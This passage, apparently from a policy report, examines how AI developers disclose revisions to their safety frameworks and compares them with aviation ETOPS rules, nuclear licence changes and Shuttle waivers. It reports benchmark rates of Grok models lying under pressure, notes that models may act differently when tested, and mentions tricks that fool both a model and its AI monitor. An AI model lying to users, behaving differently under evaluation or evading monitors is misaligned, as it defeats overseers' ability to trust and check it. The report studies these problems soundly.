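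Developers were also less clear about weakening their rules than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, their accounts failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers were therefore about as likely to omit a strengthening altogether as a weakening, but when they weakened a rule, they more often named the subject without saying whether the rule had become weaker or stronger. Microsoft, for example, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve months. Its changelog describes this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

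Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to mislead. The people who write a changelog may simply be prouder of what they added. But some omissions are important. In 2023, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. Its 2025 framework keeps only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentions the difference. Outside testing is one of the few checks on how a company interprets its own results.

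Longer accounts were not much more informative. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to do better, but eight pairs are too few to establish this. A redline avoids the problem by showing every edit. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight RSP revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision Zhu traced. To see what a redline adds, Zhu also traced the small revision from 3.0 to 3.1, which made five material changes. The redline showed all five, but on the strict reading the changelog and version history failed to identify two.

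Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version number. Most of the differences were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta deleted the words in version 1.1 that had extended its framework to models that only match the most capable ones.

### How far to trust the figures

Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disagreements. Claude models assisted with the first round of coding and repeated it, and two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty changes. No human coded the changes independently of Zhu. Anthropic's models therefore helped to assess Anthropic's policy, which is slightly awkward, but Zhu published the coding so that others can check it.

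The models' labels closely matched Zhu's on whether a change was material. They matched much less often on whether a developer had announced the change fully or only partially, and the strict rate depends on that distinction. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%. So "roughly two-thirds" is a reasonable summary of the strict result, but the 30% is less secure than its narrow confidence interval suggests.

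The study also measures whether developers disclose changes, not whether the changes are justified. For example, Meta clearly stated in its changelog that its policy for models above its "high" risk threshold had changed from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations". That counts as announced, whether or not it was wise.

### DeepMind's missing number

A weakened rule is easier to spot if it was stated in numbers. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit risk tolerance gives outsiders a reference point for seeing when a developer relaxes its standards. Google DeepMind dropped such a reference point in September 2025.

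In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, DeepMind set the first level of the AI research threshold at a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 removed the twofold figure and the dates, and compares progress with "historical rates" instead. Zhu notes that DeepMind announced the new definitions as "sharpened".

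Removing the figure does not necessarily loosen the rule, because someone could now argue that a 1.5-fold speed-up is substantial. But DeepMind will decide what counts as substantial, and can do so after seeing the result. Anthropic's estimates came so close to a factor of two that outsiders could argue about whether it had crossed its threshold. Under DeepMind's new wording, they would have no figure to compare an estimate with. DeepMind could fairly reply that "e.g." had always marked the figure, though not the dates, as an example, and Zhu's own rules generally treat examples as illustrative.

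A smaller edit probably matters more. The new text drops the word "can" and covers only a model that "has been used" to accelerate development. Suppose DeepMind's tests showed that a new model could double the pace of research, but nobody had yet used it that way. That model could cross the old threshold but not the new one. Evaluations before deployment are meant to warn of what a model could do, and under the new wording such a result would no longer be enough to trigger the rule.

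### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI did something few developers have done and made a test score a condition of release. Under xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published in August of that year, a model's dishonesty rate on a benchmark called MASK had to be "less than 1 out of 2". MASK has 1,000 questions. Testers put the model in a situation where it has a reason to lie, ask separately what it believes, and count how often its answer contradicts a belief it holds consistently.

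| Model | Model card | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4.1 (without reasoning) | November 2025 | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 (with reasoning) | November 2025 | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 (single agent) | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified MASK |

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical commentary, reports that xAI released the coding model Grok Code Fast 1 even though it was far over the limit in the company's release criterion. xAI overrode the criterion openly and gave its reasons. The override may have been harmless, since a coding tool has fewer occasions to lie about its beliefs than a general assistant does, but the criterion contained no exception for coding models.

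Grok 4.1 narrowly passed. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports worse scores than Grok 4's. With 1,000 questions, a score of 49% has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way, so a different set of similar questions could easily have put the model over the limit. A rule with a fixed cut-off needs a provision for results this close, and xAI's rule did not have one.

xAI kept the limit word for word in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the version of December. That text also describes it as "conceivable" that the benefits of a release could outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified. If xAI can set aside a failed test whenever it judges the benefits to be larger, the limit is closer to a guideline.

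xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 27% on a modified version of MASK, compared with 43% for Grok 4. Grok 4's score is the same as before, which suggests that xAI may have reused it instead of testing the model again on the modified version. If so, some of the apparent improvement could come from the change to the test. xAI did not report a score for the multi-agent version of Grok 4.20 because MASK's instructions interfered with those of the separate agents.

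xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective from 30 June, no longer includes MASK or a second numerical limit, which required models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI now promises to decide whether each risk is acceptable, with "a margin of security", but gives no figure for the risk or the margin.

xAI removed its limit on MASK scores without publishing a reason, so outsiders can't tell whether it had lost confidence in the benchmark or just didn't want to be held to a score. There was a reasonable case for dropping MASK. According to the commentary, the benchmark "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", and the limit was never very demanding, since it allowed a model to lie almost half the time under pressure. xAI doesn't seem to have removed the limit because a model was failing it, as its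 latest reported score was well inside the limit. But that score would have supported a stricter limit, such as lying one time in three, at least until xAI had a better test.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both cover revisions to developers' safety frameworks. Signing the code is voluntary, and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Zhu summarises the duties as follows.

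| | California, SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Large frontier developers | Developers that sign the code |
| When | After a material modification | At every update, with a review of the framework at least every twelve months |
| What they must provide | The modified framework and a justification | The updated framework and a changelog of how and why it changed |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days |
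| Who receives it | The public | The EU's AI Office |

Under the Californian rule, a company could loosen a threshold, release a model under the new text the next day and publish its reasons four weeks later. As Zhu describes them, neither duty requires the company to include a test result in its reasons or to wait before using the new text. These duties can help outsiders criticise a revision afterwards, but they don't stop a developer from rewriting a rule for a model that is ready to ship.

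SB 53 also leaves "material modification" undefined. xAI's revision of June 2026 is a good test of the phrase, because the law was already in force and Zhu counted 44 material changes to individual commitments. Zhu found no published justification from xAI, but may have missed one. The company could also argue that the framework as a whole had not changed materially. But the revision removed xAI's only numerical release limits, and it is hard to see how that could not be a material modification. If xAI published no justification, California has grounds to ask for one.

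A justification can also be very short. In its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic has promised to explain material updates within 30 days. It revised that document's novel-weapons threshold on 8 June 2026, one day before it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The only reason it gave in the changelog was a phrase about tracking the threat model, repeated from the same change to the RSP in May. Anthropic has since withdrawn the document's three earlier versions from the site that hosted them, so the public can see that the threshold changed but can't compare the old and new texts. This gap is less serious here because Anthropic published a redline of the RSP change.

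There is no sign yet that SB 53 has made revisions more transparent. The strict rate rose from 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect to 67% for the five after, but there are too few revisions for the increase to mean much.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it loosens or tightens the commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. Anthropic called its May change to the novel-weapons threshold a clarification. Under Zhu's proposal, it would also have had to record that the change loosened the commitment by requiring that the model replace scarce experts, and tightened it by counting a smaller scale of damage as enough.

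Zhu thinks a redline would automatically satisfy the duty. That seems too lenient, because a redline shows which words changed but not which changes matter. When Anthropic revised version 3.0 to 3.1, nothing it published made clear the direction of two of the five changes. A redline of a complete rewrite like version 3.0 would also be mostly crossed-out text, and that is when readers most need a list of changes. It would be better to require both a redline and a list, so that readers could use the redline to check the list for omissions.

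Developers would probably object to the work of listing every change. The list for version 3.0 would have had 86 entries by Zhu's count, and a company that revises its framework often would have to write such a list several times a year. But someone at the company has presumably already decided on each change, and writing a line about each is a small job compared with running the evaluations. If nobody decided on some of them, the company would benefit from finding that out before the board votes.

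Another fair objection is that people disagree about which changes are material. A company that feared a fine might list every minor edit to be safe, burying the important changes. In Zhu's study, the coders agreed closely on materiality, which suggests that clear rules would help, though the coders were all Claude models working from the same rules. A regulator could publish similar rules and ask developers to list first any changes that loosen a commitment.

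More worryingly, developers might respond to a listing duty by promising less, as they might with strict readings of ambiguous rules. Both xAI and DeepMind have already replaced numbers with general terms, and a listing duty would make the next such change easier to see but wouldn't prevent it. The duty would work better alongside a minimum standard for what a framework must contain.

Lists would also help the people who grade these policies. Zhu recommends that graders state which version they scored and rescore the policy after each revision, because otherwise a grade can rest on a promise the company has since dropped. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July, just after xAI's new framework took effect on 30 June and in the same month that Anthropic rewrote its AI research threshold, on 8 July. Anyone using the index to compare the two companies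 needs to know which versions the graders scored.

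## Aviation and nuclear power: rules that measured reliability was allowed to relax

US airlines and nuclear plant operators usually need a regulator's approval before they relax an important safety rule, whereas AI developers can loosen their safety frameworks without it. The aviation and nuclear regulators have published descriptions of the evidence they will accept. Airlines have used such evidence to get permission to fly twin-engine aircraft far from any airport, and power companies have used it to change the terms of their plants' licences.

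### From 60 minutes to 180

For decades, US rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an adequate airport, measured at the speed the aircraft could fly on one engine, so that a crew could land soon after an engine failure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could authorise exceptions, and in 1977 it let some flights over the Caribbean go up to 75 minutes from an airport.

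By the 1980s, jet engines were much more reliable than the piston engines in use when the rule took shape, and airlines wanted to fly new long-range twin-engine planes to Europe. The FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985) set out how an airline could get approval to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport. A 1988 revision raised the limit to 180 minutes. These flights became known as ETOPS, now short for "extended operations".

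The FAA authorised ETOPS through exceptions that the 60-minute rule already allowed, as it later explained (FAA, 2003). ETOPS therefore did not override the rule, because the rule specified who could grant exceptions and the FAA published its conditions for granting them. The FAA wrote the programme into its regulations only in 2007, after more than twenty years of experience.

### Two approvals, each in stages

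The FAA approved the aircraft and the airline separately. It normally assessed a combination of aircraft and engine only after airlines worldwide had run those engines for 250,000 hours. It then examined why engines had shut down in flight and what the manufacturers had done about each cause.

In 1985 the FAA required that the chance of losing both engines to independent causes be no more than one in 100 million per hour, but it set no target for the shutdown rate of a single engine. It added those targets in 1988, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007). An aircraft needed a rate of about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for 120-minute approval and 0.02 for 180-minute approval. If its rate was between the two, it could start at 120 minutes, provided the applicant showed that planned fixes would bring the rate down to 0.02. After a year it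 could move up to 180. The FAA rule in force in September 2026 still includes the 250,000-hour figure and the 0.05 rate.

The airline needed a year's experience with the aircraft before it could fly 120-minute routes, and a year on those routes before it could fly 180-minute ones. The FAA could shorten these periods for an airline with equivalent experience, but every airline had to complete a validation flight.

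The FAA loosened the limit on distance but tightened other requirements. For example, a fire in the cargo hold can force a crew to divert even when both engines are working, so the fire suppression system there had to last for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes. The aircraft also needed at least three independent generators.

After approval, the FAA kept tracking each aircraft type's worldwide shutdown rate as a 12-month rolling average. If the rate rose above the target, the FAA asked the manufacturers how they would reduce it, and could order repairs or withdraw the approval. If an airline's own programme was causing shutdowns, the FAA could shorten that airline's permitted diversion time or revoke its approval.

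Engines became more reliable under this arrangement. Before ETOPS, the FAA considered 0.02 the best rate the industry could achieve, but by 2007 rates had fallen to 0.01 or lower. The FAA credits better designs and the manufacturers' efforts to stay under the limit. Engines would probably have improved somewhat anyway, but manufacturers had a strong reason to fix faults quickly because their customers could lose permission to fly across the Atlantic after a bad year.

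### The chance of losing both engines

At the stricter rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, each engine has a 1 in 50,000 chance of shutting down in any hour. Suppose a twin-engine plane on a seven-hour flight is three hours from the nearest airport when one engine stops.

- Chance that one of the engines shuts down during the flight: 2 × 7 × 0.00002 = 0.00028, or about 1 in 3,600
- Chance that the other engine shuts down during the diversion: 3 × 0.00002 = 0.00006, or about 1 in 17,000
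- Chance that both happen: 0.00028 × 0.00006 = 0.0000000168, or about 1.7 in 100 million

Spread over seven hours, that is about a quarter of the hourly limit the FAA set in 1985. The same method shows why the FAA wanted better engines before it allowed longer diversions. An engine with the 0.05 rate exactly meets the 1985 limit with a two-hour diversion but exceeds it by 50% with a three-hour diversion.

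The calculation assumes that the first engine always fails at the worst point of the route, which is cautious. But it may underestimate the risk that the second engine also fails, since that engine has to work harder once it is alone. To account for this kind of uncertainty, the FAA let its specialists adjust the shutdown rate used for the second engine.

Nobody could have checked the final figure by waiting for accidents, because at 1.7 in 100 million, airlines would lose both engines about once in 60 million flights, or once in more than 160 years at 1,000 flights a day. Shutdowns of a single engine are common enough to count. Defense Daily calculated that at a rate of 0.01 and with 1,000 ETOPS flights a day, an engine would shut down roughly once a week. Most of these flights land safely on the other engine, so the FAA can collect a lot of evidence about the risk of a disaster before one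 happens.

But multiplying the two chances is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose one shutdown in 100 has a cause that also stops the other engine, such as contaminated fuel or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both. The chance of losing both is then at least 0.00028 × 0.01, or 2.8 in a million, about 170 times the earlier figure. Shortening the diversion would barely help, because both engines would stop at nearly the same time.

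Twin-engine airliners have lost all power from a shared cause. In 1983, one landed without power in North America because it had taken on too little fuel. In August 2001, another did the same in the eastern Atlantic after its crew failed to notice a fuel leak. The FAA wrote that "we were extremely lucky" that both landed safely. These cases show that a low rate of engine faults is weak evidence about the risk of both engines stopping together. Four engines would not have helped either aircraft, so the cases don't show that twins are especially dangerous.

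The FAA tried to limit shared causes of engine failure directly. Under the ETOPS maintenance programme, airlines needed special procedures for work on both engines, where one mistake could be repeated. In 2007 the FAA also required a low-fuel alert, but it exempted existing twin-engine designs seeking approval for up to 180 minutes. The exemption was generous, given that the FAA had just used those two landings to justify the alert.

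### Objections to ETOPS

Airlines with few aircraft complained that the shutdown rate treated them unfairly, and the FAA's figures support them. Ten twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours in a year, so one shutdown gives them a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours. They then stay above a limit of 0.01 until that shutdown drops out of the average a year later. A fleet of 100 flying the same hours per aircraft could have seven shutdowns in a year and remain under the limit.

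The FAA replied that it would not revoke an airline's approval only because of a high shutdown rate. It would first expect the airline to investigate and fix the causes, and would act if further shutdowns suggested that the fixes weren't working. This is a sensible way to treat a single event in a small fleet, but because exceeding the published number leads only to an inquiry, the system depends on the FAA being willing to act on the findings.

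Continental and United also objected to the definition of a shutdown, because they worried it would include events in which the crew had not shut the engine down. Many of the comments the FAA received were attempts to reduce the number of events that counted or to soften the consequences of a high shutdown rate. A company can meet a numerical limit by making its engines safer or by counting fewer failures, so whoever sets the limit also needs to control the definition of a failure.

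Another concern is the industry's influence. The proposal that led to the 2007 rule came from a working group of more than 50 people, many of them from airlines and manufacturers, and the FAA published it "largely unchanged". But the group also included pilots' unions, foreign regulators and organisations supporting the families of accident victims. The FAA then took public comments and altered the proposal before adopting it. It also kept the final decision on each approval.

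The 2007 rule extended some ETOPS requirements to passenger aircraft with three or four engines on flights more than 180 minutes from an airport. Operators objected that 35 years of safe flying showed they did not need such rules. The FAA answered that airlines were now using more remote routes and that some old diversion airports had closed. It cited a Boeing study of a four-engine aircraft on a 16-hour route. If the cabin lost pressure between about 7 and 12 hours into the flight, the aircraft would have to descend, where it would burn more fuel and run out before reaching either its origin or its destination. Boeing had an interest in the result, because it was selling twins that competed with four-engine airliners. But the arithmetic is a good answer to the operators, because their safe record included few flights that had tested this situation.

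The FAA also made an exception to its demand for service experience when it introduced a way, for the Boeing 777, to approve a new aircraft for ETOPS before any airline had flown it. The manufacturer had to show that the design avoided the flaws of earlier ones, carry out demanding ground and flight tests, and run a system for finding and fixing problems before and after approval. Critics of staged approval could reasonably ask why the FAA required 250,000 hours from everyone else. The best reply is that the 777's designers knew much of what to test for, because they could draw on failures in similar engines over millions of hours of operation.

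### Changing the terms of a nuclear licence

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faces a harder problem because it can't wait for meltdowns to measure how often they occur. Plant operators instead use a method called probabilistic risk assessment, in which they model the combinations of broken equipment, human error and outside events that could lead to an accident, and estimate how often each would occur. Some inputs, such as how often a pump fails to start, come from long records of real equipment, while others are closer to educated guesses.

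The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the third revision of Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes how an operator can use probabilistic risk estimates to seek a change to its plant's licensing basis, the set of rules, licence conditions and commitments under which the plant runs. For instance, an operator might ask to test a valve less often. The operator has to justify the change, and the NRC decides whether to approve it.

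The NRC expects every such change to satisfy five principles. The change must comply with current regulations, unless the operator explicitly requests an exemption. It must be consistent with defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection in case one fails. It must keep sufficient safety margins, so the plant can cope with conditions somewhat worse than expected. Any increase in risk must be small and consistent with the NRC's published safety goals. Finally, the operator must monitor the effects of the change.

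For the principle about small increases, the NRC uses two measures. Core damage frequency is the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year that would severely damage the fuel. The second measure is the frequency of large early releases, in which radioactive material escapes before emergency measures can protect people nearby. The limits for core damage are listed below, converted to accidents per million years of reactor operation.

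| Increase in core damage frequency | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| None, or a decrease | The change satisfies this principle |
| Less than 1 | The NRC will consider it, usually without an estimate of the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 | The NRC will consider it only if the plant's total is below 100 |
| More than 10 | The NRC would not normally consider it |

The limits for large early releases are ten times lower, and a change has to pass both sets.

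Suppose a plant has an estimated core damage frequency of 30 per million years. Its operator wants to test some backup pumps every three months instead of every month, and calculates that this would add 2 per million years. The new total of 32 would be well below 100, so the NRC would consider the request. If the frequency of large early releases rose by only 0.05 per million years, and the other principles were satisfied, the operator would have a good chance of approval.

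Suppose the same operator wants to keep the reactor running for long periods with one of its emergency generators out of service, which would add 20. The total would be only 50, still well below 100, but the NRC would not normally consider the change because 20 is too large an increase for a single amendment, even at a plant with that much margin.

The guidelines allow smaller increases for a plant that starts with a higher frequency. If its frequency were already 150, even the pump change that added 2 would fall outside the guidelines.

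### Why a small calculated risk isn't enough

The NRC insists on the principles about layers and margins even when an operator has shown the extra risk to be tiny, because the calculation includes only the accidents that somebody thought of and knew how to model. The NRC accepts, for example, that analysts can't yet explicitly calculate how a badly run organisation affects a plant's risk.

In a simplified example, a reactor has a main cooling system and an independent backup, and its core is damaged only if both fail. According to the operator's model, the main system fails dangerously 0.1 times per million years, and the backup fails one time in 100 when needed. The operator proposes removing the backup.

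| Core damage per million years | With the backup | Without it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in the model | 0.001 | 0.1 | About 0.1 |
| A kind of flood the analysts missed | 1 | 100 | 99 |

In the model, removing the backup adds about 0.1 core-damage accidents per million years, a tenth of what the NRC treats as a very small increase. But suppose the analysts overlooked a kind of flood that disables the main system about 100 times per million years. These floods would cause core damage about once per million years with the backup and 100 times without it. The real increase would be roughly a thousand times the calculated one, because the model omitted the accident against which the backup was most valuable.

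The backup helps only if it keeps running through the flood, so the NRC also asks operators to check for common causes of failure, such as a construction defect or a maintenance error that affects several components. An operator must consider whether its change would introduce a new common cause, make an existing one more likely, create a new link between components or weaken a protection against such failures. It must answer in words as well as numbers because the model covers only some of these causes.

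The NRC is also wary of replacing equipment with instructions. Suppose an operator wants to remove an automatic cooling valve and train staff to open another valve by hand. If its analysts assume that staff will almost always succeed, the calculated increase in risk could be very small. The NRC could still reject the change because it relies too heavily on people to do what equipment had done.

Safety margins protect against errors in the calculations. If engineers estimate that a pipe will face a pressure of 100 units, a pipe that can withstand exactly 100 is safe only if the pressure goes no higher. A stronger pipe protects the plant even when the estimate is somewhat too low, and a more precise-looking estimate is not by itself a reason to give up that margin.

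The NRC acknowledges that, in theory, it could have let operators remove any measure that wasn't needed for adequate protection and whose safety benefits did not justify its cost. It chose a stricter policy because of uncertainty and because new safety problems continue to emerge even in a mature industry.

### Objections to the nuclear guide

The operator produces the risk model and gains from a favourable result, so it could choose assumptions that make a change look safe. The NRC admits that the figures depend heavily on assumptions. The guide's main protections are independent expert review and a requirement to test whether reasonable alternative assumptions would change the conclusion. The NRC also examines the application. These checks should catch assumptions that specialists would dispute, but may miss one that the whole profession shares.

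Small increases can also add up. If an operator made 20 changes that each added 0.9 core damage accidents per million years, every one would fall below 1, but together they would add 18, an increase the NRC would not normally consider in a single request. The NRC therefore asks operators to track and report the combined effect of their changes. It also expects them to use the same analysis to find requirements that should become stricter, so that they don't use it only to remove rules they dislike.

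Critics could also object that the limits are too flexible. The NRC calls the lines between its categories "intentionally blurry" and may approve a change that slightly exceeds them, for example because the operator's analysis was unusually cautious. This makes decisions harder to predict, although a sharp line would suggest more precision than the estimates have. But an operator authorised to approve certain changes itself can't use this flexibility. If the calculated risk exceeds the guidelines, the operator must treat the change as having failed and can then take its case to the NRC. With GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, OpenAI interpreted an unclear clause in its own favour and continued.

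### How the two procedures compare with AI

Both procedures give the decision to a regulator that doesn't sell the product. The FAA and the NRC depend on companies for much of their data, and both listen to industry, so neither is fully independent. But an airline that wanted longer routes could not approve them itself, the way an AI developer can approve changes to its own safety policy.

The regulators also publish their criteria before a company applies. Commercial pressure played a large part in ETOPS because airlines wanted cheaper routes to Europe, but an airline in 1989 knew what shutdown rate its aircraft had to meet and could not renegotiate it during a bad year. OpenAI, by contrast, first publicly described the safeguards it expected of a Critical cyber model on the day it announced that Astra's were sufficient. The NRC also invites public comment on changes to its own guidance.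 In 2017 it allowed about six weeks for comments on a draft of the current version, according to its *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1285*. An AI developer could do the same without waiting for a law.

AI differs from aviation and nuclear power most in the evidence available. Airlines fly thousands of similar engines for years, and nuclear plants have long records of pumps, valves and generators. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a good record with one model may be weak evidence about the next. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, which a jet engine does not.

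Developers could still count some warning signs that are more frequent than disasters, as the FAA counts single shutdowns. One is how often an agent attacks systems outside its task, which the UK's AI Security Institute measured for Astra. If outsiders repeated such a test on every model under the same conditions, a developer could eventually point to a trend. But it would have to be careful about multiplying the failure rates of its safeguards, because a trick that works on a model may also work on the AI system monitoring it, especially if the developer built both similarly.

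Small steps would be easier to copy. The FAA raised its limit from 75 minutes to 120 and then to 180 over eleven years, and it generally required airlines to have a year of experience before each step. An AI developer whose model might be obsolete within a year could instead expand access by number of users, from 100 vetted customers to 1,000, and publish beforehand what it must observe before each increase. With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI planned to leave only weeks between the first two steps.

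Both regulators can also reverse a decision. If an aircraft's engines become less reliable, the FAA can shorten the permitted diversion time, and the airline can move the aircraft to other routes. The NRC requires monitoring that would detect failing equipment before it endangers the plant. An AI developer can similarly withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, and when it loosens a rule, it could state which results would restore the old wording. But it can't recover a model's weights once someone has stolen them, so it should demand much stronger evidence before relaxing protection against theft than before relaxing a limit on access. Anthropic could restore its pre-May 2025 rule on insider theft in a day, but that would not recover anything an employee had already copied.

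## The Space Shuttle: safe flights as grounds for relaxing limits

NASA both ran the Space Shuttle and decided whether it was safe to fly, so it needed no outside regulator's approval to make exceptions to its safety rules. It lost two shuttles, each with seven people aboard, to faults that had appeared on many earlier flights without causing an accident. Challenger broke up in January 1986 after hot gas leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Columbia broke up in February 2003 because foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing. In both cases, managers had taken the earlier flights as evidence that the fault was an acceptable risk.

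### A joint that did not meet the rule

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, with putty in front to keep hot gas away from them. Under NASA's 1977 requirements for the shuttle, a system like this had to be at least "fail-safe", meaning that the mission could still end safely after one failure. If the first ring failed, the second was meant to seal the joint.

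In a pressure test that year, the joint opened slightly, which could leave the second ring with nothing to press against. Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected the joint to tighten at ignition. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", according to the Presidential Commission that investigated Challenger. NASA adopted larger rings and thicker shims but kept the basic design. In 1980 it rated the joint Criticality 1R, the category for parts with a backup, although it wrote in the same entry that nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once the pressure had risen.

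After more tests in 1982, Marshall accepted that the backup was unreliable and changed the rating to Criticality 1, for parts whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. This was an honest response to the test results. But a Criticality 1 part did not meet the fail-safe rule, so NASA needed a waiver to keep using it, as the Presidential Commission explains. An official at headquarters signed one on 28 March 1983, and the next shuttle flew on 4 April. Two managers said NASA had approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead, but the official denied this.

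The waiver overrode the fail-safe rule for one part. Managers then carried on as if the second ring worked. In February 1985, reviewers at headquarters accepted damage to the first ring partly because of "redundancy", two years after NASA had officially stopped relying on the second ring.

### How erosion became acceptable

NASA and Thiokol had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one of them, and the review for the next flight did not mention the damage. After two more rings eroded in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches. Thiokol had also found that a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed in laboratory tests. NASA approved the next flight on that basis.

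The prediction failed in April 1985, when the first ring in the joint between a booster and its nozzle never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches. The second ring held but also eroded.

| Erosion of an O-ring | Depth in inches |
|---|---|
| Expected by the designers | 0 |
| Worst found between booster segments, November 1981 | 0.053 |
| Maximum predicted in 1984 | 0.090 |
| Depth at which a test ring still sealed, as cited in 1984 | 0.095 |
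| Depth at which a test ring still sealed, as cited the night before Challenger's launch | 0.125 |
| Found in a nozzle joint after the April 1985 flight | 0.171 |

A NASA manager later defended the margin as "a factor of two and a half" by comparing 0.125 with 0.053. The margin between the predicted 0.090 and the 0.095 that NASA had cited in 1984 was only about 5%.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, objected to calling either figure a safety margin. Officials had claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion went only a third as deep as a cut that made a ring fail. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman compared this to claiming a safety factor of three for a new bridge because a crack that appeared under its normal load went only a third of the way through a beam. He argued that such a bridge has already failed to perform as designed,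 and that nobody knows how far the next crack will go.

The remaining rubber would have been reassuring only if engineers had understood what limited the erosion. Feynman found that Thiokol had fitted its erosion formula to scattered data, with some points at twice the predicted value. With an error of that size, a predicted erosion of 0.090 inches could actually be 0.180 inches, deeper than any cut at which a test ring was known to seal.

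The record of safe landings was also weak evidence. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Even at the engineers' estimate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99²⁴, or 79%, so the record could hardly show which group was right. The damaged rings were more informative, but NASA counted an eroded ring as a success if the joint held, whereas the FAA counted an engine shutdown as a failure even if the aircraft landed safely.

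Feynman found a similar drift in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. To certify an engine for a given running time, NASA originally wanted two sample engines to run for twice as long without failing. When turbine blades began to crack, NASA set the blades' limit at 1,375 seconds, when it had found the earliest cracks, instead of at half that time. Finally, managers argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman conceded that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them in time, but he doubted that NASA knew this.

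### A launch constraint waived six times

After the April 1985 flight, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint. Marshall's definition required the problem to be solved before the next launch, or good reason to conclude it would not happen on that flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for six consecutive flights. He told the Presidential Commission that the constraint required him to check whether the latest damage was within past experience. That test is much easier to pass, and it gets easier as the damage gets worse, because each new worst case becomes part of past experience.

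Before each flight, technicians pumped air into the joints to check for leaks. Mulloy thought the April damage happened because the pressure had been too low to reveal a bad seal behind the putty. NASA raised the pressure in two steps, but the stronger test blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings in flight. With each increase, the share of flights with damage to a nozzle joint rose, from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew about this and accepted it to make sure the rings were sealing. That may have been a reasonable trade-off, but it made damage a normal part of almost every flight.

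The constraint covered only the nozzle joints, while the joint that failed on Challenger was between two segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that if the erosion analysis had failed for one kind of joint, NASA should have doubted it for the other. Senior managers outside Marshall did not know about the constraint. Five days before the launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy called an error. The Thiokol engineer who had proposed closing it told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it".

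### The night before the launch

The forecast for 28 January 1986 put the joints at about 31°F, just below freezing. Thiokol's engineers had found that cold rubber was slow to spring back. At 75°F, a compressed ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest flight so far. On that flight, a lot of soot had blown past the first rings.

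According to the Presidential Commission, Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule "on the eve of launch", after 24 successful flights without it. Another Marshall official, George Hardy, said he was appalled by Thiokol's advice but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, and one of them told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol withdrew its objection. Lund said afterwards that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", whereas Thiokol normally had to prove that it was ready.

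Mulloy's complaint had some merit. If a contractor could invent a limit the night before a launch, it could stop any flight, and the engineers admitted that they could not quantify the risk. But their advice would have tightened the rules, and following it would have meant waiting for warmer weather.

There was arguably already a written limit. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, understood that the boosters were qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy said this figure referred to the average temperature of the solid fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this was absurd, because so much fuel would stay warm for hours however cold the rest of the rocket became. The organisation that wanted to go ahead also chose the reading of the rule that allowed it, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

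### The flights left off the chart

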